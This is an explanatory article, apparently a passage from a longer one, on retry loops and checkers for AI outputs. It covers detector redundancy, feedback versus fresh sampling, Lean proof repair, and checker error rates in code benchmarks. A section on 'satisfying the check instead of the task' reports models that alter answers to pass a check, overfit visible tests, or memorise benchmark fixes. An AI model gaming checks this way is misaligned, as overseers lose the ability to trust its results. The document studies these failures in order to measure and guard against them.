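| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 90.4% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 86.7% | 93.2% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
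| 4 | 88.6% | 95.0% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 90.3% | 95.6% | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Adding one different detector raised coverage as much as adding four camera views. Adding YOLOv11n, a newer detector from the same family, raised coverage to 85.5 per cent, about as much as adding a second view did.

The vote got worse with every added view, even though coverage rose. The side views contained right answers that the centre view lacked, but voting didn't select them. Voting among detectors worked better, but its best score, 0.61 with four detectors, was only slightly above the 0.59 scored by RetinaNet alone, the best of the five.

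Nagao and Machida also counted how many whole images contained errors, which gives an estimate of β. The detector made at least one error in 31.1 per cent of the centre images, and it made errors in both the centre view and the first side view in 28.7 per cent of cases. So when it failed on the centre view, it also failed on the side view about 92 per cent of the time. All five views contained an error in 25.8 per cent of cases, so a perfect checker with four re-runs could have found an error-free output for only about one in six of the images that failed at first. The extra views look less useful by this measure than by coverage because a single error anywhere in an image counts as a failure.

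The experiment may also underestimate how much extra cameras help, because the researchers scored every view against the objects visible from the centre camera. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes. From a camera 30 centimetres to the side, a pedestrian half a metre wide appears displaced by 60 per cent of their own width, whatever their distance, so the overlap is only a quarter of the total area. Unless the system corrects for the displacement, a perfect detection from the side camera counts as an error. Nagao and Machida themselves attribute the lower scores of the side views to displaced and hidden objects.

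A system that uses a second camera therefore has to convert its answers to the first camera's view, just as the program in the mast example would have to rotate a position back. The conversion requires an estimate of each object's distance, and a wrong estimate introduces a new error.

### An object the model has never seen

Changing the input helps only if the change has a known effect on the right answer, moves the input out of the failure region, and does not make the input harder for the model.

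Suppose a car's detector never saw an overturned lorry in training and mistakes one for part of a bridge. Adding slight noise, shifting the image or waiting for the next frame would meet the first and third conditions, but every new image would still show an overturned lorry. The failure region contains nearly all pictures of overturned lorries, so β is close to 1. A much larger change wouldn't help either. If the picture still shows an overturned lorry, the detector still fails, and if the change makes it look like something else, the right answer changes too.

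Comparing the outputs could do harm here, because the model would label the lorry as part of a bridge in every version, and that agreement would look like confirmation. Replacing the image with the most similar one from a stored collection might well produce a picture of a real bridge. An attacker who can anticipate the changes may also be able to design an input that fools the model in every version.

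Using a different sensor is more likely to help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines how far the errors of perception networks coincide and concludes that designers can't assume the networks are independent, even when they use different sources of data. It adds that its findings don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. A lidar network trained on the same kinds of objects as the camera network might also fail to recognize the lorry.

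The lidar's raw measurements are more useful in this case because they show something solid on the road whether or not a network can classify it. Ordinary code can compare them with the camera network's output and reject that output if it marks the road as clear. Re-running the camera network on changed images would probably produce the same result, but the car can brake without identifying the object.

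## Does it help to tell the model what the checker found?

When a language model retries, its prompt can include the rejected answer and the reason it was rejected. This feedback adds information about the last answer and leaves the question unchanged, whereas re-expression puts the same question in another form.

Take the faulty leap-year function that tests only for divisibility by four. It fails a test on the year 1900. The program that runs the loop then builds a second prompt (`%` gives the remainder of a division):

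```
Write a function is_leap(year) that returns True for leap years.

The previous answer was:
    def is_leap(year):
        return year % 4 == 0

It failed this test:
    is_leap(1900) returned True, expected False
```

If the next answer is right, there are three possible explanations. The new sample might have been right even with the original prompt. Including the old answer in the prompt and marking it as wrong may have helped. Or the specific content of the message, the year 1900, may have pointed the model to the missing rule about centuries.

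An experiment that separates these gains has to compare feedback with fresh sampling, which sends the original prompt again, and give both methods the same number of model calls. Giving them the same number of tokens is a stricter test, because feedback makes the prompts longer. If each rejected answer and the checker's message together take 500 tokens, and every prompt contains the whole history, feedback adds 52,500 input tokens over 15 attempts.

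### Early experiments with GPT-4

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem that ordinary code can check. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem disguised with odd names, such as "succumb" for an action. A plan validator checked the plans.

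The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts with each of the three feedback methods, and each prompt contained all the earlier answers and messages.

| Problem | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
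| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. This fits the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld well. In the Game of 24, feedback did better than fresh sampling after 15 attempts, but 25 fresh samples did better still, and fresh sampling doesn't lengthen the prompt with each attempt.

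Blocksworld is a clear exception. GPT-4 solved 27 more problems when told the first error than when told only that the plan was wrong, and 19 more than with 15 fresh samples. The paper understates this result when it says there is very little difference between the levels of feedback. The advantage disappeared in Mystery Blocksworld, although the validator reported the same kinds of error there. GPT-4 could apparently use the messages only when the action names made sense.

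Olausson, Inala and colleagues made a similar comparison for programs in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). After a failed test, the model wrote an explanation of the failure and then a repaired program. Each repair counted as one sample. On the APPS programming problems, ten initial GPT-4 programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh samples, while two initial programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 fresh samples. A repair is more likely to succeed if the program is already nearly correct, and ten initial programs are more likely than two to include a nearly correct one.

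Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain why 40 programs written by GPT-4 failed, and collected two explanations for each program. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6 per cent of the time when it used the programmers' explanations, compared with 33.3 per cent when it used its own. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. So even when an error message is correct, a model can misinterpret it and make a bad repair.

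### How the old answer can hold back the next one

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured the three gains separately. The experiment used 378 short Python tasks and three small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). After a failed first program, each method had up to eight more attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

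| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh samples | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program, with a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program, with the test's input and outputs | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis by the model | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, drawing new samples added 18.3 percentage points over the first attempt. Showing the model its failed program reduced that gain by 6.1 points, and the content of the feedback message didn't recover any of the loss. Comparing feedback only with the first attempt would have shown a gain of 12.2 points, even though new samples alone did better. Drawing new samples also produced the fewest output tokens at every model size. With the largest model, the differences between the retry methods were not statistically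 significant.

Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so a program in the prompt makes a similar program more likely. When the prompt contained the previous attempt, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of fresh samples. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect.

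Anchoring does less harm when the first answer is close to right. Showing the failed program lowered the score by 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that solved 20 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, but by 1.9 points for the largest Qwen model, which solved 71 per cent.

The content of a message can matter even for very small models. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where eight earlier samples had all failed. Each method had four more attempts:

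| What the prompt added | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh samples) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic remarks | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from the failed test | 26 |

Giving the model facts from the test offset the harm of showing it the failed program, but worked no better than sampling a new program from scratch. The facts did better than generic remarks, but this result reversed in a small separate sample, so the advantage may not be robust.

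Anchoring may not be the only obstacle. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that language models resist correct external feedback. The paper rules out several explanations, including the models' confidence and their familiarity with the data, but finds no definite cause. Sampling the answers differently helped only modestly.

### When a more detailed message helps

A failed test shows that the final result is wrong, but it may give little information about where the fault is. Suppose a function should add up the even numbers in a list but adds up the odd ones. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the test reports "expected 6, got 4". An *execution trace*, which records the variables' values at each line, would show the function adding 1 and then 3.

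Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, describe this difference in bits of information. If the fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit, and usually much less. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely corrections and the model tries one that fails. The remaining uncertainty falls from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 999, a gain of about 0.0014 bits. Write L for the faulty line and I(L; x) for the number of bits that x gives about it. Then

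```
I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; returned value) ≤ I(L; trace)
```

The trace determines the returned value, which determines the verdict, so each step can lose information about the fault but cannot add any. This limits how much information a message can contain, but a model may be unable to use all of it.

To test this, Adnan and Kuhn took tasks that Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters had failed to solve with ordinary error messages and five repairs. They then allowed six new model calls per task, either as fresh samples or in a new loop that added a trace after failed tests:

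| Set of tasks | Cases | Solved by fresh samples | Solved with one trace | Solved with traces of all failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench (algorithm contests) | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, models solved 29.5 per cent of the cases when given one trace and 22.4 per cent with fresh samples. (The abstract gives 26.7 per cent for the trace, which doesn't match the paper's own counts.) The advantage grew with the size of the model. The smallest solved 93 cases with the trace and 84 with fresh samples, while the largest solved 58 and 34. The trace also made the models less anchored to their earlier program. They resubmitted an identical one 8 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they had only ordinary error messages.

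The LiveCodeBench difference is small enough to be chance, but there is a good reason for the trace not to help there. If a program uses the wrong algorithm, the trace accurately records that algorithm's steps and doesn't contain the right one. Adding more traces also made results worse on all three sets, perhaps because longer prompts distracted the models.

These 2026 experiments used models from 2024 that are much weaker than the leading 2026 models. Verma's results suggest that anchoring harms strong models less, but strong models also gain a lot from fresh samples. On the research problems in *FrontierCS* (2025), GPT 5.1 Thinking had a pass rate of 57 per cent with one sample and 84 per cent with five. Feedback would have to beat 84 per cent to be worth using.

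A message that identifies the defect can still help a strong model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of deliberately flawed answers with and without feedback. A small model fixed 77.9 per cent of the answers with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it. For a large model, the figures were 95.6 and 86.3 per cent. Both methods started from the old answer, so the difference comes from the feedback. However, the feedback was the kind that users give, not the output of a checker, and the comparison does not include new answers generated from scratch.

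### Repairing proofs with Lean's messages

The best evidence for feedback comes from theorem proving. When Lean rejects a proof, its messages can include the goals that remain unproved or a mismatch between two types of object. *Compile to Compress* (2026) observes that proofs with different wording but the same error message often need similar corrections. A model can therefore learn kinds of correction that work for many theorems.

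Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained models to do this. In the last stage of training, half of the inputs asked for a new proof and half asked for a correction of a failed one. They tested the models on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 competition problems at high-school level. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one of the proofs. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the results were:

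| Method | Most model calls per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 fresh proofs | 32 | 88.1% |
| 64 fresh proofs | 64 | 89.8% |
| 32 proofs with up to 2 corrections each | 96 | 90.4% |
| 128 fresh proofs | 128 | 90.5% |
| 32 proofs with up to 5 corrections each | 192 | 92.7% |
| 256 fresh proofs | 256 | 91.0% |
| 8,192 fresh proofs | 8,192 | 92.2% |

The paper's main comparison is between 88.1 per cent without corrections and 90.4 per cent with them, but the corrected proofs could use three times as many calls. At a similar number of calls, two corrections did about as well as fresh sampling. Five corrections were clearly more efficient, since the scores from at most 192 calls and from 8,192 fresh proofs differed by only about one problem.

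The advantage also holds when counting tokens instead of calls. Each conversation with up to five corrections could contain 128,000 tokens, and each fresh proof 30,000. At these limits, 32 corrected conversations contain 4.1 million tokens, while 256 fresh proofs contain 7.7 million and solve fewer problems. When Lin and colleagues removed Lean's error messages from the prompts but kept the corrections, performance fell significantly, so part of the gain came from the content of the messages.

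*OProver* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed budget between new proofs and corrections. With 64 calls, for example, a system could start 64 proofs, or start eight and allow eight rounds for each. On most of the test sets, results kept improving up to 16 rounds per proof. On PutnamBench, which has harder problems from a university competition, about eight rounds worked best. Starting too few proofs is risky if each has little chance of success.

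Some wrong proofs are much easier to repair than others. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and ran five separate repair attempts on each, with up to 32 rounds. The system usually repaired some of the proofs within a few rounds and rarely repaired others. Success depended more on the starting proof than on chance variation between runs. A revision can also make a proof worse, so the paper's proposed system revises the best proof so far instead of always revising the latest one.

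A simpler precaution is to start again after a set number of corrections. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a prover that by default makes two corrections before starting a new proof, for up to 32 passes.

### Re-running only the steps that failed

In a task with many steps, feedback can also show which steps need repeating. *NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which language models analyse recorded network traffic, for example to find signs of an attack. One model plans the steps and records which steps use the results of others. Another writes a short piece of Python code for each step.

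Before each snippet runs, ordinary code checks whether its tool calls have the required arguments, whether its variables exist, and whether it imports only approved libraries. If a check fails, the model writes the snippet again, so no time is spent running the faulty one. Such mistakes are common. When Fu and colleagues tested five language models on a simple task without these protections, at most 78 per cent of the snippets ran correctly.

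Each snippet runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that the system destroys afterwards. The system keeps only the step's intended results, so a failed step can't leave half-finished data behind. A recovery block restores its variables for the same reason. If the snippet crashes, the model receives the error message and the log, writes a new snippet and runs it on the same inputs.

Sometimes the cause lies in an earlier step. In this hypothetical analysis, the classifier in step 4 crashes because step 2 left out one of the measurements it needs:

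| Step | Uses results from | Time | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the recording | – | 20 minutes | Keep |
| 2. Measure packet sizes | 1 | 1 minute | Write again and re-run |
| 3. Measure the time between packets | 1 | 1 minute | Keep |
| 4. Classify the connections by packet size | 2 | 1 minute | Re-run |
| 5. Look for regular timing | 3 | 1 minute | Keep |

Repeating every step would take 24 minutes, while repeating only steps 2 and 4 takes two minutes. If the repair fails, the planning model replaces the faulty step and the steps that depend on it, using different tools. These checks and error messages mostly show whether the code can run. A snippet that reads the wrong hour of traffic may run without an error, in which case no repair starts.

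Lin and colleagues tried something similar within a single proof. They used Lean to isolate the unproved part, asked the model to prove only that part, and put the result back into the proof. This raised the share of MiniF2F problems solved at a given budget by one to two percentage points.

### Satisfying the check instead of the task

Telling the model which check failed can lead it to focus on passing that check rather than on doing the original task correctly. Suppose the invoice checker reports that charges of 40 and 26 don't add up to a total of 65. If the second charge was really 25, the model could change the total to 66 and pass the check with both the charge and the total wrong.

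Feedback can therefore lower ε, the error rate per attempt, while raising p_a, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer. The invoice checker had ε = 0.10, p_a = 0.20 and p_r = 0.05, so 2.3 per cent of the readings it accepted were wrong. Suppose feedback halves ε to 0.05 on later attempts but raises p_a to 0.50, because more of the remaining errors fit the check. The odds that an accepted reading is wrong are then

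```
(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.50 / 0.95) = 0.028
```

That is an error rate of 2.7 per cent. The answers that pass are slightly less reliable than before, even though the model makes half as many mistakes.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. After the failed test on 1900, a model might write a leap-year function that accepts years divisible by four unless they are also divisible by 100. The new function passes that test but is wrong about 2000, which was a leap year. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, ordinary repair left 27.8 per cent of the unsolved LiveCodeBench cases with a program that passed every visible test but failed hidden ones. Fresh samples can also fail this way, so the figure doesn't show how many of these failures feedback caused.

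More capable models can have the same problem. *SEAR* (2026), which had language models write control programs for robots, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overfitted the validation set, so its programs were fitted too closely to the development cases. Very direct feedback may encourage this. In *SocraticPO* (2026), a teacher model guided a student model during training. Letting the teacher see the right answers made the student perform worse in most cases, and the paper suggests that overly direct hints encouraged shortcuts.

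One precaution is to use one check for feedback and a different one to decide whether to accept the answer. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to repair software using the results of one test, without showing it the test's code. The final version is then evaluated on the full test suite, and a repair that makes forbidden changes to the tests earns no reward. If the system also puts the results of the final check in the prompt, the two checks are no longer separate, because the model can use those results to target the final check in its next attempt.

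## What do the checker's own mistakes cost in practice?

The best data on checkers' false acceptances and false rejections come from code generation. Measuring these mistakes requires a more accurate check of the same outputs, which is fairly easy to build for programs. Researchers use a small set of tests as the checker and a much larger set to find out whether the accepted programs work.

### Passing the small test suite and failing the large one

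In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few tests that come with each task as the checker, and the many more tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the judge. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, 1,000 from a weak model that seldom passed any tests, and 50 on MBPP.

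One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program also dropped the decimal part of each number, so 2.7 became 2. The small test suite missed this because it contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one.

Stroebl and colleagues dropped tasks with faulty or contradictory tests, which left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. They dropped every task on which some program failed the small suite but passed the large one, since this would be a false rejection. The remaining data therefore contain no false rejections (p_r is zero), and the study measures only the effect of false acceptances.

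The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Re-running can't reduce this share, so it limits how accurate a weak model can get. For example, if GPT-4o got 85 per cent of tasks right at the first attempt, and only 80 per cent of a weaker model's accepted programs were right, the weaker model couldn't match GPT-4o however often it was re-run. These percentages are hypothetical, but several of the models were in this position. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

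### When another attempt does more harm than good

The researchers then gave each accepted program one point if it was right and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong, testing penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. A task without an accepted program scored zero. They shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit on the number of attempts. Running the model carried no penalty, so extra attempts could lower the average score only through wrong answers.

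The best limit was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model. When the penalty was low, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama family than for the other models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

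Later acceptances are more often wrong because the easy tasks leave the loop first, as the clear invoices did. The paper gives values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It solves 58 per cent of the tasks easily, with an 87 per cent chance per attempt, and has a 13 per cent chance on the rest. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give:

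| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Share that are hard | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 117 | almost all | 16 | 25 | 62% |

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs λ, and no answer is worth 0. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if

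```
share of its accepted answers that are wrong < 1 / (1 + λ)
```

If λ is 1, the limit is 50 per cent, so the second attempt helps but the third does harm. If λ is 2, the limit is 33 per cent and the system should stop after one attempt. If λ is more than about 5, even the first attempt does more harm than good. A useful fallback lowers the limit, because an accepted answer then replaces something better than no answer.

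### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, p_a, differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Iyengar measured p_a in 2026 using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and found that it is higher for stronger models. Across 17 models, HumanEval's small test suite accepted between 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs (for Vicuna-7B, a weak model) and 31 per cent (for GPT-4o). The same ordering appeared on MBPP and contest problems.

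Both findings can be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Suppose the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent. The odds that an accepted program is wrong are then

```
weak model:   (0.90 / 0.10) × 0.015 = 0.135, or 12% wrong
strong model: (0.10 / 0.90) × 0.31  = 0.034, or 3% wrong
```

The strong model's accepted programs are still more reliable, but the checker divides their odds of an error by only about 3, compared with 67 for the weak model. An engineer who replaces the model therefore has to measure p_a again.

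Checkers that give a score can partly avoid this problem because their pass threshold can be adjusted, whereas a test suite has no threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (learned models that score answers) on the outputs of a small and a large Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When the threshold was set so that 90 per cent of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 did.

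These HumanEval results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the best numbers of attempts may not apply to the leading models of 2026. There is newer evidence that stronger models are harder to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers used in training, reports that one language-model checker without an answer key accepted 32 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers and 83 per cent of a strong model's.

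### Finding one right answer among thousands

Making many attempts is most useful when right answers are rare but easy to recognize. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, coverage for an open model from DeepSeek rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. Re-running could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

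Coverage keeps rising with more samples because they eventually include unlikely right answers. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 samples have a 63 per cent chance of including a right answer, and 10,000 samples almost certainly include one. The model must have some chance of success, though. The Pythia models solved none of the contest programming problems, even with 10,000 samples each.

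In this example, the system still has to find one of about ten right answers among 10,000 samples. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in 100, it accepts about 100 wrong answers along with the ten right ones, so the first accepted answer is wrong ten times out of eleven. For the first accepted answer to be right nine times out of ten, p_a, the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts, must be no more than about one in 9,000.

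Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs, but ordinary mathematics problems have no equivalent checker. On 128 problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting and reward models to select answers, the share of problems answered correctly rose, in the best case, from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

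Even the SWE-bench Lite result assumes a checker that developers would seldom have, because the tests came from the human fix for each issue and wouldn't exist while the issue was unsolved. The same tests both checked the fixes and determined the final score, so any wrong fix that passed them counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap they found if they had judged programs only with the small test suites.

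### When the checker rejects right answers

False rejections can do little harm or a lot, depending on whether they recur on the same task. If a checker rejects half of all right answers at random, and never accepts a wrong one, the system needs twice as many model runs on average. But if it rejects every right answer to a particular task, the system can never solve that task, however many times it re-runs the model. Each re-run is also another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. If 2 per cent of attempts at such a task produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts, the system delivers a wrong answer 18 per cent of the time when allowed ten attempts, and 64 per cent of the time when allowed 50.

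OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents many such tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues that engineers had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 issues that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in another 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

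For example, one issue was a request for a program to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, which was introduced in the human fix and did not appear in the issue. A correct fix that used any other name failed with an import error. A model may pass anyway if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter from the software's release notes.

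OpenAI then recommended a different set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, and a group of engineers then reviewed them separately:

| Audit | Tasks in the set | Tasks reviewed in detail | Flawed tasks | Share of the whole set |
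|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 27% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 34% |

A separate, unreviewed audit in the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

These percentages count flawed tasks, so they don't estimate p_r, which measures how often a checker rejects right answers. A flawed task may reject all right answers or only some. The SWE-bench Pro figures also include tests that are too lenient, which the agents found in 4.1 per cent of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. Models now pass up to 80.3 per cent of the tasks in this set, so they must pass some of the flawed ones. Both audits reviewed only selected tasks in detail, so the others may contain flaws that nobody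 found.

Developers can easily blame the model when a checker rejects correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild old software. Its developers found 28 defects in their checkers, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One defect came to light when three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer, which included a scale factor the specification had never defined.

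A false rejection does the most harm when the system allows only one attempt. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose fixes went through a language-model checker. With one attempt, the agent solved 32.5 per cent of the issues without the checker and 25.1 per cent with it, because the checker discarded correct fixes and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to use no checker with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more. This comparison counts a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, so a strict checker may still be better where wrong fixes do more harm than missing ones.

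### Rule-based and model-based checkers

The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use checkers to train models, by rewarding each answer that the checker accepts. On mathematics, rule-based checkers compare the model's answer with a known right answer. They rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7 to 14 per cent of right ones on average, often because of differences in format such as "1/2" and "0.5". Language-model checkers more often accept wrong answers. There are exceptions, such as the reward model in the last row below:

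| Checker | p_a | p_r | Effect on the odds of an error, p_a / (1 − p_r) | Training signal, J = 1 − p_a − p_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | none found | 10.4% | – | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | × 0.40 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, on a calibration set | 2.0% | 39.2% | × 0.03 | 0.59 |

A checker can be adequate for training but poor for a retry loop, or the reverse. In the simplest analysis of training, random checker errors slow learning by the factor J, which is similar for the last two checkers. In a retry loop with independent attempts, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong would be about 12 times as high with the language model as with AceMath-7B-RM, but the loop would need more attempts with AceMath-7B-RM. The p_a for AceMath-7B-RM may also be too low, because researchers measured it on answers they had deliberately corrupted.

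A model trained against a checker can also learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts, and in some experiments this ruined the model's performance. Re-running doesn't change the model, so it can't learn this way, although feedback from the checker can still steer the next answer towards passing.

The low false-acceptance rate of rule-based checkers doesn't carry over to most retry loops either, because these checkers compare the output with the right answer, and a system that already had that answer wouldn't need to run the model. In practice, ordinary code has to rely on tests or invariants, which can accept wrong answers. The original MBPP tests, for example, accepted 15.3 per cent of one model's programs that the extended tests rejected. Test suites written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9 per cent of model-written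 repairs to test suites were defective and rejected the correct reference program.

### Estimating p_a and p_r before deployment

An engineer can estimate both probabilities by running the model and the checker on inputs with known answers. The sample has to include outputs the checker accepted as well as those it rejected. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only issues that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding false rejections but could provide little evidence about false acceptances.

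Estimating p_a takes more labelled inputs than estimating p_r, because only wrong outputs can be used to measure it. With 1,000 labelled invoices and an error rate of 10 per cent, about 900 readings are right and 100 are wrong. If the checker rejects 45 of the right readings, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p_r is about 4 to 7 per cent. If it accepts 20 of the wrong ones, the interval for p_a is about 13 to 29 per cent. If it accepts none of the 100, p_a could still be as high as 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that p_a is below 1 per cent, the engineer would need about 300 wrong readings, all rejected by the checker, and so about 3,000 labelled invoices.

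When the right answers aren't available, as with programs, a stricter check can be used instead. Language models can easily write tests for this, but the tests are often poor. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human reviewers rated only 21 per cent of model-written tests as correct and complete, and another 53.6 per cent as correct but incomplete. Adding more tests from the same source may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models tasks with a false premise and used model-written tests to choose among 64 programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference to how often a wrong program was chosen on HumanEval+, and little difference on MBPP.

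A better approach, proposed in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), is to search for valid inputs on which competing programs give different outputs, then add those inputs to the test suite. If an input has only one correct output and two accepted programs disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong.

The engineer should also inspect a sample of the cases where the checker and the judge disagree, because the judge makes mistakes too. According to Gupta and Joshi, only about half of the apparent false acceptances on MBPP were wrong programs. Some benchmark tasks are ambiguous. One HumanEval+ test requires a program to return an empty list when given an empty list, and rejects a program that reports an error instead.

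Averages can hide differences between easy and hard inputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 0.6 per cent of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent of those to the hardest quarter. Iyengar predicted the gain from asking language-model judges nine times instead of once on a set of science questions, with 64 samples per question. Average error rates gave a prediction of 10 points, and each question's own rates gave 4.6. The real gain was 4.8. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) evaluates reward models separately on hard problems, which the model solves less than a fifth of the time.

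Second and later attempts need their own estimates for the same reason, but few inputs reach them. In the example with clear and faded invoices, 1,000 labelled invoices produce only 68 accepted second readings. The engineer can get more data by running the model 20 times on each labelled invoice, checking every reading, and shuffling the order of the readings many times, as Stroebl and colleagues did with their programs. This requires no further labelling, because every reading of an invoice has the same right answer. Shuffling works only if every attempt uses the original input. If the system changes the input or adds feedback after a rejection, the test has to do the same.

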